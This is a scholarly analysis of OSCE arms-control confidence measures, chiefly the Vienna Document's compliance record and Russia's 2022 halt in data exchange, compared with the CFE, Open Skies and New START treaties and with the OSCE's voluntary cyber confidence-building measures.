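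Guzman's own answer to the puzzle is that a state that breaks a legal commitment loses reputation, but the other parties do not gain what it loses. Compensation, if they had agreed on it, would at least go to the injured side. Governments that expect some breaches may therefore prefer a form in which the violator loses less, even though this makes breaches more likely. This seems plausible for routine failures under the Vienna Document, such as a late report or an exercise that grows beyond its planned size. It is less convincing for a hidden invasion force, where the neighbours would want the violator to lose as much as possible.

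Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) identifies three ways an agreement can be harder or softer: whether it creates a legal obligation, how precise its rules are, and how far the parties let someone else interpret and apply them. Hard law makes promises more credible and disputes easier to settle, but it takes longer to negotiate and requires governments to give up some sovereignty, which is an especially serious loss in security matters. Softening one or more of the three elements lets states agree sooner and learn how the rules work before they commit further.

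Measured this way, the Vienna Document is very precise, creates no legal obligation and delegates almost no authority. The Conflict Prevention Centre can report that a return is missing, but it cannot rule that a state has violated the text. This combination suits armies because officers cannot check a vague promise to be open, and a major power will accept exact rules more readily if no outside body can interpret them against it. The argument about learning also fits the early history, as states moved from voluntary notices in 1975 to firm ones with inspections in 1986. It does not fit the years since 1999, because states have changed the rules very little despite learning a good deal.

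Raustiala, in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), objects to the idea of a scale from soft to hard law. In his view an agreement is either legally binding, which he calls a contract, or not, which he calls a pledge. He separates this legal form from the agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, and from how well the parties can check on each other. Governments choose each of these features separately, although people tend to assume that a treaty must be deep and well verified and a pledge shallow and unverified. Raustiala suspects that governments sometimes weaken the content or the checks in exchange for legal form.

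The European agreements support treating legal form separately from verification and limits on forces. The Vienna Document and the Global Exchange of Military Information are both pledges, but only the Vienna Document allows inspections. The Open Skies Treaty is a contract with elaborate checks, since its whole purpose is observation flights, but it does not limit anyone's forces. A pledge, however, can limit forces. The members of the CFE Treaty, which set ceilings on tanks, accepted national limits on military personnel in a 1992 agreement known as CFE-1A, and Glod notes that these personnel limits were only politically binding.

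Evidence from Europe gives less support to Raustiala's suspicion about weaker content. The CFE Treaty was legally binding, required huge cuts and was closely verified. But it may well be an exception, because its parties negotiated it as the Cold War was ending, when the Soviet Union was unusually willing to accept large reductions.

Guzman and Meyer observe in *International Soft Law* that scholars have not agreed on why states use such agreements, or even on whether "soft law" is a coherent category. Koremenos (2011) wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested Lipson's ideas. She also quotes Cogan's argument that informal agreements let powerful states have a larger role that a formal text could not openly give them. That argument fits the Forum poorly, because San Marino and the United States have the same veto there.

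### Two agreements from November 1999

The OSCE's Istanbul Summit offers a rare chance to compare a politically binding document with a treaty. The Forum adopted the Vienna Document 1999 on 16 November, and the members of the CFE Treaty signed an adapted version of their treaty that same week. The governments, the subject and the political climate were largely the same. The table adds three other texts for comparison.

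| Agreement | Legal form | States agreed on it | It took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | Treaty | November 1990 | November 1992 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | March 1992 | January 2002 |
| Vienna Document 1999 | Political | 16 November 1999 | 1 January 2000 |
| Adapted CFE Treaty | Treaty | November 1999 | Never |
| Vienna Document 2011 | Political | 30 November 2011 | 1 December 2011 |

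The adapted treaty was overdue because equal ceilings for the two blocs made little sense by 1999, when the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and some of its former members were joining NATO. After three years of negotiation, the parties replaced the bloc ceilings with national and territorial ones. They also improved the inspections, opened the treaty to all OSCE states and required states to get a host country's consent before stationing troops there.

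All the parties had to ratify the new version before it could take effect, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine did. The NATO members insisted that Russia first withdraw its troops and military infrastructure from Moldova and Georgia, which they understood it had promised to do in Istanbul. The two sides never resolved this dispute, and Russia suspended the original treaty in response. A last attempt at a compromise failed in 2011.

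Governments in NATO countries deliberately held back ratification because it was their best means of putting pressure on Russia. Ratification gave them a second chance to refuse after signing, whereas the Vienna Document took effect about six weeks after its adoption without any further decision. A state that wanted something in return for its agreement had to ask for it before the document was adopted on 16 November.

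The promises about Moldova and Georgia were political commitments made at the summit, and Western governments took them seriously enough to hold up a treaty over them for more than a decade. This is good evidence for Schachter's claim that states can treat a nonbinding undertaking as a real constraint, although here the undertaking helped to destroy a binding one.

Once states agree, a politically binding document clearly takes effect faster than a treaty, but the political form does much less to help them reach agreement. The 2011 edition of the Vienna Document took one day to enter into force, after what the OSCE called an 11-year deadlock. Turkey and Cyprus still attached interpretative statements to the decision, according to the OSCE's *Journal of the 665th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*.

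The two 1999 texts also differed greatly in substance, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of legal form. The adapted treaty would have capped tanks in each country and touched on NATO's enlargement and the presence of Russian troops abroad. The Vienna Document 1999 mostly refined measures that states were already carrying out. If the new tank ceilings had been proposed in the Forum as a politically binding decision, the NATO members could have withheld their agreement for the same reason.

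The durability of political commitments is harder to judge. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 but went on exchanging data under the Vienna Document for well over a decade. That might mean political commitments last longer than treaties, or only that Russia found it easier to report its tanks than to accept limits on them. The Vienna Document still nominally applies to all 57 states, but this is weak evidence of durability because states cannot formally leave it.

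A better test would compare two agreements with the same content but different legal forms. The 1992 troop limits come closest, since they applied to the same countries alongside the CFE Treaty's weapon limits. But governments had attached them to the treaty, so no one can know how long they would have lasted without it.

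## Whether states complied, and why

When a state fails to send data it has promised, the Forum's chair writes to ask why. The OSCE's *Mécanisme d'avertissement et de rappel révisé* (2002), a Forum decision called the Announcing and Reminding Mechanism in English, sets out the steps. It covers all the agreed confidence measures and the other commitments that arise from the Forum's decisions. An annex lists 13 yearly deadlines, beginning in April with the questionnaire on the Code of Conduct. The most important is 15 December, when states are due to exchange their annual military data under the Vienna Document.

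### What follows a missed deadline

For the December data, the procedure runs as follows.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 October | The Conflict Prevention Centre reminds all states of the deadline. Any state may ask it for technical help |
| 15 December | The data are due |
| By 29 December | A state that missed the deadline writes to the chair with its reasons and a new date. The Centre passes this on to everyone |
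| After 29 December | If no explanation has arrived, the chair sends a reminder letter in the Forum's name and tells the plenary |
| Four weeks after the letter | If there is still no explanation, the chair contacts the state directly to ask why it has not replied, what the obstacles are and whether it needs help |

A state that ignores both the letter and the chair's call faces no penalty and keeps its veto. The chair reports to the plenary on the "general state" of these last contacts, which need not involve naming the government concerned. In theory the state would have to explain itself again at the annual review, but the Forum has been unable to agree on holding one.

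A government can also stop the process early with a bad explanation. In *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*, a statement for Russia's delegation, Kravchenko (2025) lists three letters that Russia received from the Estonian chair in May 2025 about defence planning, the Code of Conduct and the Global Exchange of Military Information. The Global Exchange letter is dated 22 May, eight days after the two weeks for explanations ran out, so the chair was following the timetable fairly closely. Russia answered all three letters by saying that it could not fulfil its commitments in the current circumstances, so the other states received an explanation but no data.

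Kravchenko then asked which other governments answer such letters, and whether the chair would circulate their replies as it does with Russia's. Outsiders cannot tell from the public journals. At the plenary of 10 December 2025, five days before the data were due, the chair raised the reminder mechanism under "any other business". The OSCE's *1123rd Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2025) lists no other speaker on the subject and names no late state.

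Governments have more information about compliance than the public does. They receive the Conflict Prevention Centre's regular summaries of which states have submitted what information, and the OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No.2/07* concerns a further report on recent trends in implementation. The public has to rely mainly on assessments published by individual governments. The fullest is the US State Department's yearly report to Congress, which gives details and dates but comes from an interested party.

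### The annual returns

Published counts of the December returns come from different observers and follow different rules. The table below draws on four sources: a diplomatic cable from the US Mission to the OSCE, *CFE/CSBM* (2008); Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023); Glod's figure; and the US State Department's 2025 report on 2024.

| Exchange | States that reported | States that did not |
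|---|---|---|
| Data for 2009, as of 30 December 2008 | 45 of 56, plus two with nothing to declare | Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan. Five very small states had yet to confirm that they had nothing to declare |
| Data for 2023, as of February 2023 | 50 of 57 | Russia, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan. Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine were "on delay" |
| "In 2023", by Glod's count | 52 of 57 on time | Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, which usually send nothing, and Russia; some others were late |
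| Data for 2024 | No total given | Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Uzbekistan |
| Data for 2025 | No total given | Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Uzbekistan |

Most governments still send their figures, and the number that don't has hardly changed. Four states with armed forces had not sent theirs at the end of 2008, and the State Department names four for 2024 and again for 2025. The four in 2008 were all in Central Asia, but one of the four is now Russia, whose figures most of Europe would like to see.

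Uzbekistan last sent data on 12 February 2003, two months late. It then missed 22 deadlines in a row, up to December 2024, with the reminder procedure in force throughout. Kyrgyzstan's last return dates from the start of 2014. Turkmenistan, by contrast, has resumed its annual reports, and in 2024 it accepted every inspection other states requested, including one led by Lithuania with American inspectors on the team.

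The 2023 counts of 50 and 52 states may differ because they were made at different times or cover different exchanges. The category "on delay" is a more serious problem because it makes Armenia's compliance look better than it is. Armenia has announced a delay of unspecified length every year since 2020, citing its conflict with Azerbaijan, and has sent nothing.

The US State Department's lists of offenders are also a poor guide to the trend. The 2020 edition of its *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* has a Vienna Document entry only for Russia, although Uzbekistan had by then been silent for 17 years. The 2023 edition has entries for six states, and the next two editions have five and four. These changes partly reflect what the department chose to write about. None of the four editions has a Vienna Document entry for Ukraine, although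 Ukraine told the Forum in November 2022 that it would not take part in the coming exchange. This omission gives some support to Kravchenko's complaint that Western delegations never mention Ukraine's lapses.

There is less evidence for the period since then. Russia was still refusing in June 2025. Routine work continued elsewhere. *USAF hosts DTRA delegates for the Vienna Document* (Talley, 2025) reports that American personnel held a two-day Vienna Document exercise at an air base in England in November 2025. The OSCE's June 2026 article accurately describes confidence measures as "agreed commitments with compliance mechanisms attached to them", though one of those mechanisms is just a letter.

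### When Russia stopped

Russia sent its last annual data on 15 December 2021. It missed the next deadline and announced that it would not send the data in a letter to the Forum's chair, which European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) dates to 16 January 2023. Hernández, who first reported on the letter, gives the day as 16 January 2022. That must be a misprint, because in the letter Russia refuses to provide data for 2023 and cites a Czech decision of July 2022. The misprint may also explain why Glod dates the end of Russia's data sharing to a few weeks before the invasion. In early 2022, Russia did stop hosting inspections and visits to check its data, for which it blamed the pandemic.

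Russia's own letters therefore date the halt well enough. It sent another one on 15 January 2024, refusing that year's data as well.

The 2023 letter arrived 18 days after the deadline for explanations. The filing rules gave some support to Gavrilov's argument that any Russian data would reach Czechia and Ukraine. Under the Forum's Decision No. 2/22, adopted in November 2022, a state sends its annual data over the Communications Network, attached to a notification addressed to all participating States. Russia did not block that decision, but refused to file two months later.

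In March 2023 Nikolay Kobrinets, a department director at the Russian Foreign Ministry, told TASS that "we do not renounce our obligations" and that further steps would depend on what other states did. He also said that Ukraine's forces might use the information. Kravchenko repeated both arguments in 2025, claiming that Western governments had passed information on Russian sites to a "third party" that used it for attacks.

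If Russia stopped sending data because Czechia and others had stopped sending theirs, it could resume once they did. If it fears that its data would help Ukraine choose targets, it will presumably send nothing while the war lasts, whatever Czechia does. The second reason seems the more serious one, because the United States and many other states kept sending Russia their data and got nothing back (US State Department 2024).

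In 2024 Russia still sent a quarterly summary of its notifications, though it had no other notifications to summarize. The summary shows at least that Russia's station on the Communications Network was working.

### Zapad-2025

Zapad is a large exercise that Russia and Belarus usually hold every four years in western Russia and Belarus. The 2025 exercise took place in September, and it was on the agenda of the OSCE's *1108th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*, held by early June. The Forum therefore knew of it about twice as far in advance as the Vienna Document requires for a large exercise.

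Belarus told the Forum that it had invited NATO and EU members to observe under the Vienna Document and that they had ignored the invitation, according to TASS's *Minsk sees Europe coming to understand need for contacts with Belarus*. It added that some defence attachés from NATO countries had dropped out at the last moment, on instructions. No state asked for an inspection, which Belarus called a "missed opportunity". The OSCE's Secretary General, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, sent an observer from the Conflict Prevention Centre. Poland closed its border with Belarus.

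This is one party's account, and it gives no troop numbers. A host can invite observers voluntarily, so the invitation does not show how large the exercise was. Belarus also spoke only about its own territory. If Russia followed its 2024 practice, it did not notify the other states of any activity on its side of the border.

Belarus has a reasonable complaint about the Western policy against inspections, although that policy let it offer openness at very little risk. Western governments had good reasons for distrust after 2022, but inspections are meant for that situation. If they had requested one, they would either have seen the troops or been able to record a refusal.

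Under the Vienna Document's procedure on hazardous military incidents, a state can ask another to explain, without delay, an accident or stray weapon that affects it. Glod reported in March 2025 that no state had ever invoked the procedure, and she suggested using it for drones. A suitable case arose that September, in the weeks around Zapad. According to Belarus, Polish and Belarusian air defence duty officers were in direct contact about drones during an overnight exchange of strikes between Russia and Ukraine. The procedure may have stayed unused because duty officers can talk within minutes, whereas a formal request goes through capitals and becomes a diplomatic event.

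### Incapacity, evasion, refusal and war

The failures have different causes, and a reminder letter helps with only some of them.

Some governments lack the staff or equipment to comply, and thirteen deadlines a year is a lot for a small ministry. Kyrgyzstan, which has an army to report on, is also disconnected from the Communications Network. In 2023 the United States offered Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan a phased plan for returning to the Vienna Document, but neither had returned by the end of 2024. Turkmenistan's recovery suggests that attention from other governments can help, though American outreach may not have been the cause.

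Lack of capacity cannot fully explain why Uzbekistan did not notify the other OSCE states of any exercise in 2024. It hosted a two-week exercise with India that April, and a defence ministry that can organize such an exercise can probably also report it. Kyrgyzstan's failure to report is odder. Secrecy was hardly the reason, since the military alliance it belongs to publicized its 2024 exercises in press releases. Most likely, both governments see little benefit in reporting to Vienna and nobody forces them to.

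Other states follow the text but defeat its purpose. The Vienna Document limits how many inspections a state must accept in a year. Glod reports that Russia and Belarus often used up their quotas early by inviting each other, which left few inspections for other states. Russia also left one type of armoured reconnaissance vehicle, the BRM-1K, out of its annual data for years, while every other country that owned it reported it. Pandemic rules also let states avoid inspections. At the end of 2024, Armenia, Poland, Russia and Tajikistan still had official pauses on inspections because of COVID-19, though Tajikistan accepted an inspection anyway and Poland voluntarily hosted an observation of a military activity.

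A third group of failures consists of open refusals, and not only by Russia. Czechia stopped applying the document to Russia in 2022, and Russia says the Netherlands removed it from the mailing list for notifications. Russia's letter accused 29 states of sending notifications late. Kravchenko's list for 2025 gives the reference numbers of five notifications that never reached Moscow, mostly invitations to observe military activities, so other governments could easily check them. Many of his complaints, though, including some against the United States and Germany, are about lateness, which is a much smaller failure than withholding the figures for an entire army.

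A country under attack also has an obvious reason to withhold a list of its units and their locations, and Ukraine and Armenia both stopped or delayed their returns during conflicts. But Azerbaijan, Armenia's opponent, kept all its Vienna Document commitments in 2024, according to the State Department.

The best-known failures concern Ukraine and combine several of these causes. In 2021 Russia refused to explain its troop presence near the Ukrainian border but accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In February 2022 it saw "no grounds" for the consultation Ukraine had requested, according to TASS. The US State Department concluded that Belarus had failed that year to give accurate and timely notice of the Russian force on its territory, to invite observers, and to consult its Baltic neighbours in good faith.

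Smaller lapses are easier to repair. In November 2022 Azerbaijan promised to announce its main exercise of the following year, but it did not. American officials in Baku raised this with the defence ministry in December 2023, and Azerbaijan then notified the other states. The notice came too late to serve as a warning because the exercise was over, but the government did accept that it owed one.

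### How the treaties fared

Russia's record under legally binding agreements is no better. It abandoned the CFE Treaty and, after more than 530 observation flights, the Open Skies Treaty. Before leaving Open Skies, Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad, Chechnya and the area near the Ukrainian border, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The closest parallel is New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty in February 2023, about a month after its letter to the Forum, and stopped sending the required data and notifications. The US State Department (2025) says that the suspension is legally invalid and that withholding the data and notifications violates the treaty. It describes Russia's conduct under the Vienna Document only as "non-adherence", because it reserves "violation" for legally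 binding agreements. In practice, Washington stopped receiving the information required under both agreements.

One binding agreement that held was reached under the arms control part of the Dayton accords. In June 1996, soon after fighting one another, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia and what was then the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia accepted ceilings on heavy weapons. They eliminated over 6,500 weapons by November 1997. According to the OSCE, they had eliminated more than 10,000 by 2026, and teams had carried out more than 830 inspections.

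| Agreement | Legal form | Checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | Political | Inspections and visits | Most states still report. Russia stopped in December 2022 |
| Global Exchange | Political | None | Russia was withholding its data in 2025 |
| CFE Treaty | Treaty | Inspections | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | Observation flights | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
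| New START | Treaty | Inspections | Russia stopped sending data in February 2023 |
| Dayton agreement | Treaty | Inspections | Still working in 2026 |

### What explains the record

In December 2008 Russia withheld its data under the legally binding CFE Treaty but submitted its data under the politically binding Vienna Document on time. A likely reason is that the Vienna Document return was "significantly less detailed", according to the American cable. Russia also wanted to escape the CFE Treaty's limits. So the content of the two agreements probably mattered more than their legal status.

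In its return from the same month, Azerbaijan declared 161 more tanks and 119 more artillery pieces than the CFE Treaty allowed, and both excesses had grown since the year before. It was honestly reporting its own breach of legally binding limits. It seems that a government may find it easier to report excess weapons than to give them up, even when the law requires both.

Outdated thresholds explain even less of Russia's halt, because the annual data exchange doesn't depend on them. A state must submit its figures every December even if it holds no exercises, and Russia, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan withhold theirs. The thresholds do matter for notices of exercises, though the 2012 amendment helped a little and neighbours may agree on lower thresholds among themselves, as the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* explains.

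The effect of on-site checking is harder to judge. It does not keep a state in an agreement, since Russia stopped participating in three treaties that had thorough checks. Russia also stopped supplying data to the Global Exchange, which nobody can inspect, so the absence of checks did not keep it participating either. Checks may even give a government a reason to leave once it regards the inspectors as enemies. Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, said in August 2022 that without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information".

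Russia closed its territory to inspectors in early 2022 and withheld its data at the end of that year. The end of inspections may have led it to withhold the data, but Russia invaded Ukraine between the two events, so their order doesn't establish the cause. Inspections were frequent under the Dayton agreement, but the governments also wanted the peace to last and outside powers pressed them to keep it, so that case doesn't isolate the effect of inspections either.

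Of the possible explanations, shared interest fits the record best. States comply while they expect to gain from others' compliance. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, written when he was a senior State Department official, Ford (2020) reviewed 35 years of American assessments and found that Moscow's compliance varied with the security climate, improving after the Cold War and worsening again as tensions returned. Russia also stopped providing data under the Vienna Document and New START at nearly the same time, which is consistent with this explanation. The record in Central Asia fits too, since governments there have less to learn from an exchange centred on Europe's large armies.

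This explanation can become circular. If the only evidence of a state's interest is that it complied, the theory can account for any outcome. It also does not easily explain why Russia still submitted its data each December from 2014 to 2021, after it had annexed Crimea and while its relations with the West were terrible. Perhaps Russia still valued what it received in return. It may also have thought the data harmless until Ukraine could use them against it.

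The comparison is enough to reject legal status and thresholds as the main causes of Russia's halt. It cannot cleanly separate the effect of shared interest from that of checking, because governments tend to accept intrusive checks when they already want an agreement to work. For five of the six agreements, the table largely records what Russia did, so it provides little evidence of how a legal obligation would affect Uzbekistan.

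### Whether enforcement would have helped

Glod counts the lack of enforcement among the main weaknesses of the OSCE's agreements, since a state can disregard them without serious consequences. The treaties collapsed too, which counts against the view that the Vienna Document would have survived if it had been legally binding. But the treaties had no real enforcement either, so the lack of enforcement may still help explain the collapse.

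Governments put pressure on Russia in two opposite ways, and both failed. Czechia withheld its co-operation, which Russia gave as its reason for withholding data from all 56 other states. The United States kept sending its data and appealed to Russia to do the same. Western countries also imposed very heavy economic sanctions on Russia over the invasion, but these did not stop the war. A penalty from the Forum for missing data was therefore unlikely to make Russia share it again, and Russia would have had to agree to any such penalty in advance.

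Enforcement might work better on states that have no strong reason to refuse. Uzbekistan has ignored its deadlines for over twenty years without penalty. Even a mild penalty, such as losing access to the other states' data until it sends its own, might change that. But the penalty might just as easily lead Uzbekistan to stop attending, since it apparently does not value the data much. Offers of help carry less risk, and Turkmenistan has resumed reporting without any penalty.

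## Carrying the model over to cyber security

Most of the Vienna Document deals with things that officers can count, such as tanks, troops and the days left before an exercise. In April 2012 the OSCE Permanent Council created an informal working group to draft confidence measures for cyber security, where there is much less to count (Decision No. 1039). The Council adopted 11 measures in December 2013 (Decision No. 1106) and five more in March 2016 (Decision No. 1202).

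The measures are meant to prevent mistaken accusations. If a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, investigators may trace it to servers in a neighbouring country, but criminals may have rented those servers, or a third government may have planted false clues. Radicevic writes in the OSCE Yearbook that even a correct and timely attribution can fail to link the attacker to a state. In *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study for the European think tank interface, Pleil (2025) writes that no such false-flag operation has so far led to an escalation between states. The lack of such cases makes it very hard to show that the measures have prevented anything.

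### What the states agreed to

These are the main measures. The full list of 16 is in the journal of the OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016).

| Measure | What a participating State is asked to do |
|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 7: threats and policies | Share its views on cyber threats, its strategies and its policies, to the extent it chooses |
| 3: consultation | Talk to other states when a cyber incident could cause political or military tension |
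| 6: legislation | Have laws that let its police and other authorities exchange information quickly |
| 8: contact points | Name a contact, update the details every year and report changes within 30 days |
| 9: terminology | List its national terms with definitions, and later try to agree on a common glossary |
| 11: meetings | Send experts to the working group at least three times a year |
| 15: critical infrastructure | Work with others to protect systems such as power grids, and adopt a national scale for the seriousness of incidents |
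| 16: vulnerabilities | Encourage people who find security flaws to report them responsibly, and share the remedies |

The other measures concern workshops, secure channels, partnerships with companies and general co-operation.

The states agreed on the second set of measures two years after Russia annexed Crimea, in a working group that the United States chaired. At the meeting where they adopted it, Ukraine accused Russia of continuing aggression. Russia still joined the consensus and said the adoption confirmed that states could agree on information security "regardless of the political situation". Eight months later, Russia refused to reissue the Vienna Document.

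### How the design differs

Nearly every cyber measure contains the word "voluntary" or "voluntarily", so a government that does not share its cyber strategy breaks no commitment. Under the firmer wording of measures 5, 8 and 11, states "will" use the OSCE for dialogue, name a contact point and meet. The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* calls the whole set non-binding but adds that all 57 states made a political commitment to adhere to it. In practice, each government has promised to take part but decides how much to disclose.

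The working group belongs to the Permanent Council's Security Committee, not the Forum. This suits the subject, since much of the work falls to civilian agencies, police and private companies, and the group's members are mostly cyber diplomats and security experts. It also changes the procedure. According to Pleil, unlike the Forum's chair, the group's chair sets the agenda, which always includes an item for national updates. The group still needs consensus for new measures, but in 2017 the states decided to concentrate on existing ones, so it has had little to decide since.

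The biggest difference is that the cyber measures include no inspections. An inspector can count the tanks in a depot, but anyone can copy malware and send it around the world in seconds. States have not agreed on what a cyberweapon is, and a program that finds weak points in a network is as useful to defenders as to attackers. Inspectors would also need access to a government's own systems, which could show them where those systems are weak. Some attacks involve no weapon that an inspector could find. Pleil gives the example of Chinese groups that break in through legitimate services and then use administrative tools already on the victim's computers.

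As Pleil points out, states accept intrusive inspections of nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so sensitivity alone doesn't rule out inspections. But nuclear inspectors have physical material to measure. Cyber spending would not be a good substitute measure, because a cyber budget doesn't divide neatly into attack and defence. Pleil thinks staff figures, together with information about new military or intelligence units, might at least reveal trends, but none of the 16 measures requires states to share either.

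The cyber measures also contain nothing like the Vienna Document's advance notice of exercises. Announcing a cyber operation would usually ruin it, because the target could close the gap in its defences, whereas an army can still hold a manoeuvre it has announced. A rule covering only cyber exercises would be easier to keep but would reveal less about what governments actually do.

Visits are the closest equivalent to inspections in cyber security. Cybil Portal's *Strengthening the work of the CBM 8 PoC crisis communication network* describes a project that arranges visits between the contact points of "non-like-minded States" and presents them as a continuation of the OSCE's older military practice. Officials can get to know one another and see how the other side organizes its work, but they can't establish what the host is able to attack.

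### A query from one contact point to another

The 2013 measures proposed using the Communications Network for cyber messages, subject to a further decision. The Forum, which owns the network, made that decision in 2017 in *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 5/17*. This took almost four years, but it gave the cyber group a secure channel without the cost of building one. According to the OSCE, the application that carries formal arms control messages now carries cyber messages too.

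The states have nine standard templates for these messages, including ones for reporting an incident, requesting information, expressing concern and asking for consultations. Suppose malware shuts down several hospitals in Norland, the imaginary state from the earlier example, and the country's technicians trace the attack to servers in neighbouring Sudland. A query could go as follows.

1. Norland's contact point looks up Sudland's in a directory that the OSCE Secretariat keeps on POLIS, its online platform. Most states list a technical contact in their computer emergency response team and a policy contact in the foreign ministry.
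2. Norland fills in the template for requesting information, gives the times of the attack and the addresses of the servers, and sends it over the Communications Network.
3. Sudland's contact passes the request to the people who can examine the servers.
4. Sudland replies, perhaps that a criminal group had rented the servers and that the police have now shut them down.
5. If Norland does not believe the answer, or gets none, it can express concern or ask for consultations under measure 3.

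Sudland does not have to reply, and the measures set no deadline. Norland cannot check the answer on site, and it has to decide how much to reveal about how it traced the attack, because those details also show what its technicians can do. The procedure is most useful when Sudland's government had nothing to do with the attack and wants to prove it. A guilty government can deny everything, as it can when another state asks about its troops.

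### Drills and real incidents

The OSCE tests whether the contacts answer. The Secretariat ran its first communications check in November 2016, according to an OSCE timeline, and now runs two a year. Contacts have 24 hours to confirm their details in a simple check, and 48 hours in a harder one to deal with a fictional cross-border incident using POLIS and the templates. The Forum's own network has no comparable published drill.

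Pleil reports a good response rate but gives no figures. The Secretariat tells the states how many contacts took part and how fast they responded, without naming anyone. A government therefore cannot learn from these reports whether the neighbour it worries about most ever responds. Anonymity presumably makes states more willing to take the test, but it removes the pressure of being seen to fail.

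Formal participation is high. About 60 per cent of the states had named a contact point in 2015, and all but one had by 2024. The Secretariat encouraged this through training, study tours and, from 2019, a yearly meeting of the contacts. Szilvia Tóth, the OSCE's cyber security officer, described the network in 2024 as "not simply a virtual phonebook but a living community".

There is some evidence of real use, although the Secretariat does not track it. Pleil collected three cases that governments had described at the United Nations:

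- Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident.
- The Czech Republic warned the others about attacks on hospitals during the pandemic.
- Germany has shared information on major incidents since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on an IT company that serves local authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia.

Only the Kazakh case resembles Norland's query, and Pleil does not say which state received the Kazakh message or whether that state answered. The Czech and German messages were warnings, which are useful but do not test whether a suspected state will explain itself.

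No state has used the cyber consultation measure in a real case, although states have invoked the Vienna Document's consultation procedure many times. Germany and Switzerland worked out a procedure for the cyber measure, and states tried it in exercises in 2024 and 2025. States have also had occasions to use it. For example, Denmark told the United Nations in 2022 that Russia was using malicious cyber operations in its war against Ukraine.

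### How much the measures have changed

Pleil rates 11 of the 16 measures as widely implemented (for terminology, only the first stage), four as implemented but not widely, and one as impossible to judge for lack of data. These ratings are generous. The consultation measure counts as widely implemented because of the exercises. The measure on legislation counts largely because 85 per cent of OSCE states have signed or ratified the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which entered into force nine years before the measure existed. 35 states have or are developing a scale for the seriousness of incidents, but many of them are EU members that EU law had already pushed to do so.

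Pleil distinguishes "explicit" implementation, in which a state acts because of a measure, from "implicit" implementation, in which it furthers the same aim for its own reasons. Much of the recorded implementation is implicit. In Raustiala's terms, the measures have little depth, because they cover things that most governments wanted to do anyway.

The work on terminology shows the method's uses and limits. In 2020 Serbia had university students search 225 national documents on POLIS, and they found more than 1,800 terms. The resulting public glossary now has over 2,000, so a diplomat can look up what another government means by a "cyber incident". The states had also promised to try to agree on common definitions, but they have dropped that goal because the choice of words reflects political disagreements. Even the OSCE's own label, "cyber/ICT security", is a compromise between camps.

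The measures were written to stop cyber incidents from turning into conflicts between states, so the number of attacks is a poor test of them. Glod nevertheless reports growing doubts about their effectiveness, because cyberattacks keep increasing in number and sophistication. Some participating States are themselves suspected of carrying out or supporting attacks.

Her stronger criticism is that nobody systematically checks whether states do what they agreed to. She suggests regular reporting, peer reviews or independent assessments. Even without inspections, the Secretariat could easily publish how many states answered each communications check and how many queries the contacts sent, without revealing any secrets. Without these figures, even a sympathetic outsider has to rely on a few anecdotes.

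### Why the group is still meeting

In March 2025 Glod described the working group as one of very few in the OSCE in which Russia still took part. That sentence still contains an editor's note, "to double check", so it is not firm evidence. There is much better evidence that the group has continued to meet. It met on 25 November 2025, according to the OSCE (2025), and again in Vienna on 2 June 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *Interregional Luncheon on Confidence-Building for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) independently mentions the June meeting.

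The contact points met on the days before and after the group's June session. The OSCE counted 63 representatives from 41 states, compared with 86 from 51 states two years earlier. That is a large drop, though travel budgets may explain it and two figures are too few to show a trend. The OSCE's account does not list the countries, so it is unclear whether Russia attended. One topic was how to make the contacts more aware of the existing mechanisms, which suggests that some don't know the procedures well.

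An obvious explanation for the group's survival is that it asks for so little. Russia's statements support this. When the Council adopted the 2016 set, Russia stressed that the measures were voluntary, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2016) listed their voluntary nature among the main elements of its approach that the text had taken into account. The measures also don't require the kind of information about its army that Russia later refused to share. They cover details such as a contact's telephone number, which does not help an enemy choose targets.

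But even measures that demand little can lapse. Governments had only to attend and talk at the Forum's yearly discussion of the Code of Conduct, yet it did not take place from 2022 to 2024. The United States and Russia once had their own cyber measures, which were hardly more demanding than the OSCE's and included links between their emergency response teams and a direct telephone line between senior officials. According to Pleil, these lasted only until Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014.

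The cyber group's procedure probably also helped, because most of its work no longer needs a decision by all 57 states. Since 2018 a government or group of governments has been able to "adopt" a measure, which means writing a paper on how to carry it out, sending questionnaires to the others and organizing events. Pleil identified 26 adopters for 11 of the measures. Voluntary contributions pay for many of the activities, so the long deadlock over the OSCE's budget did less damage here. Germany, the Netherlands and the United States financed the 2026 meeting of contact points. But a few Western governments could end much of this work by withdrawing their money.

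Russia may also have stayed because it wants a say in international rules on information security, which it has described as a field where co-operation should steadily grow. The evidence does not show whether it stayed for this reason or because the measures require little of it. A version with inspections would probably have failed, even if states had agreed to one, given what happened to inspections under the Vienna Document.

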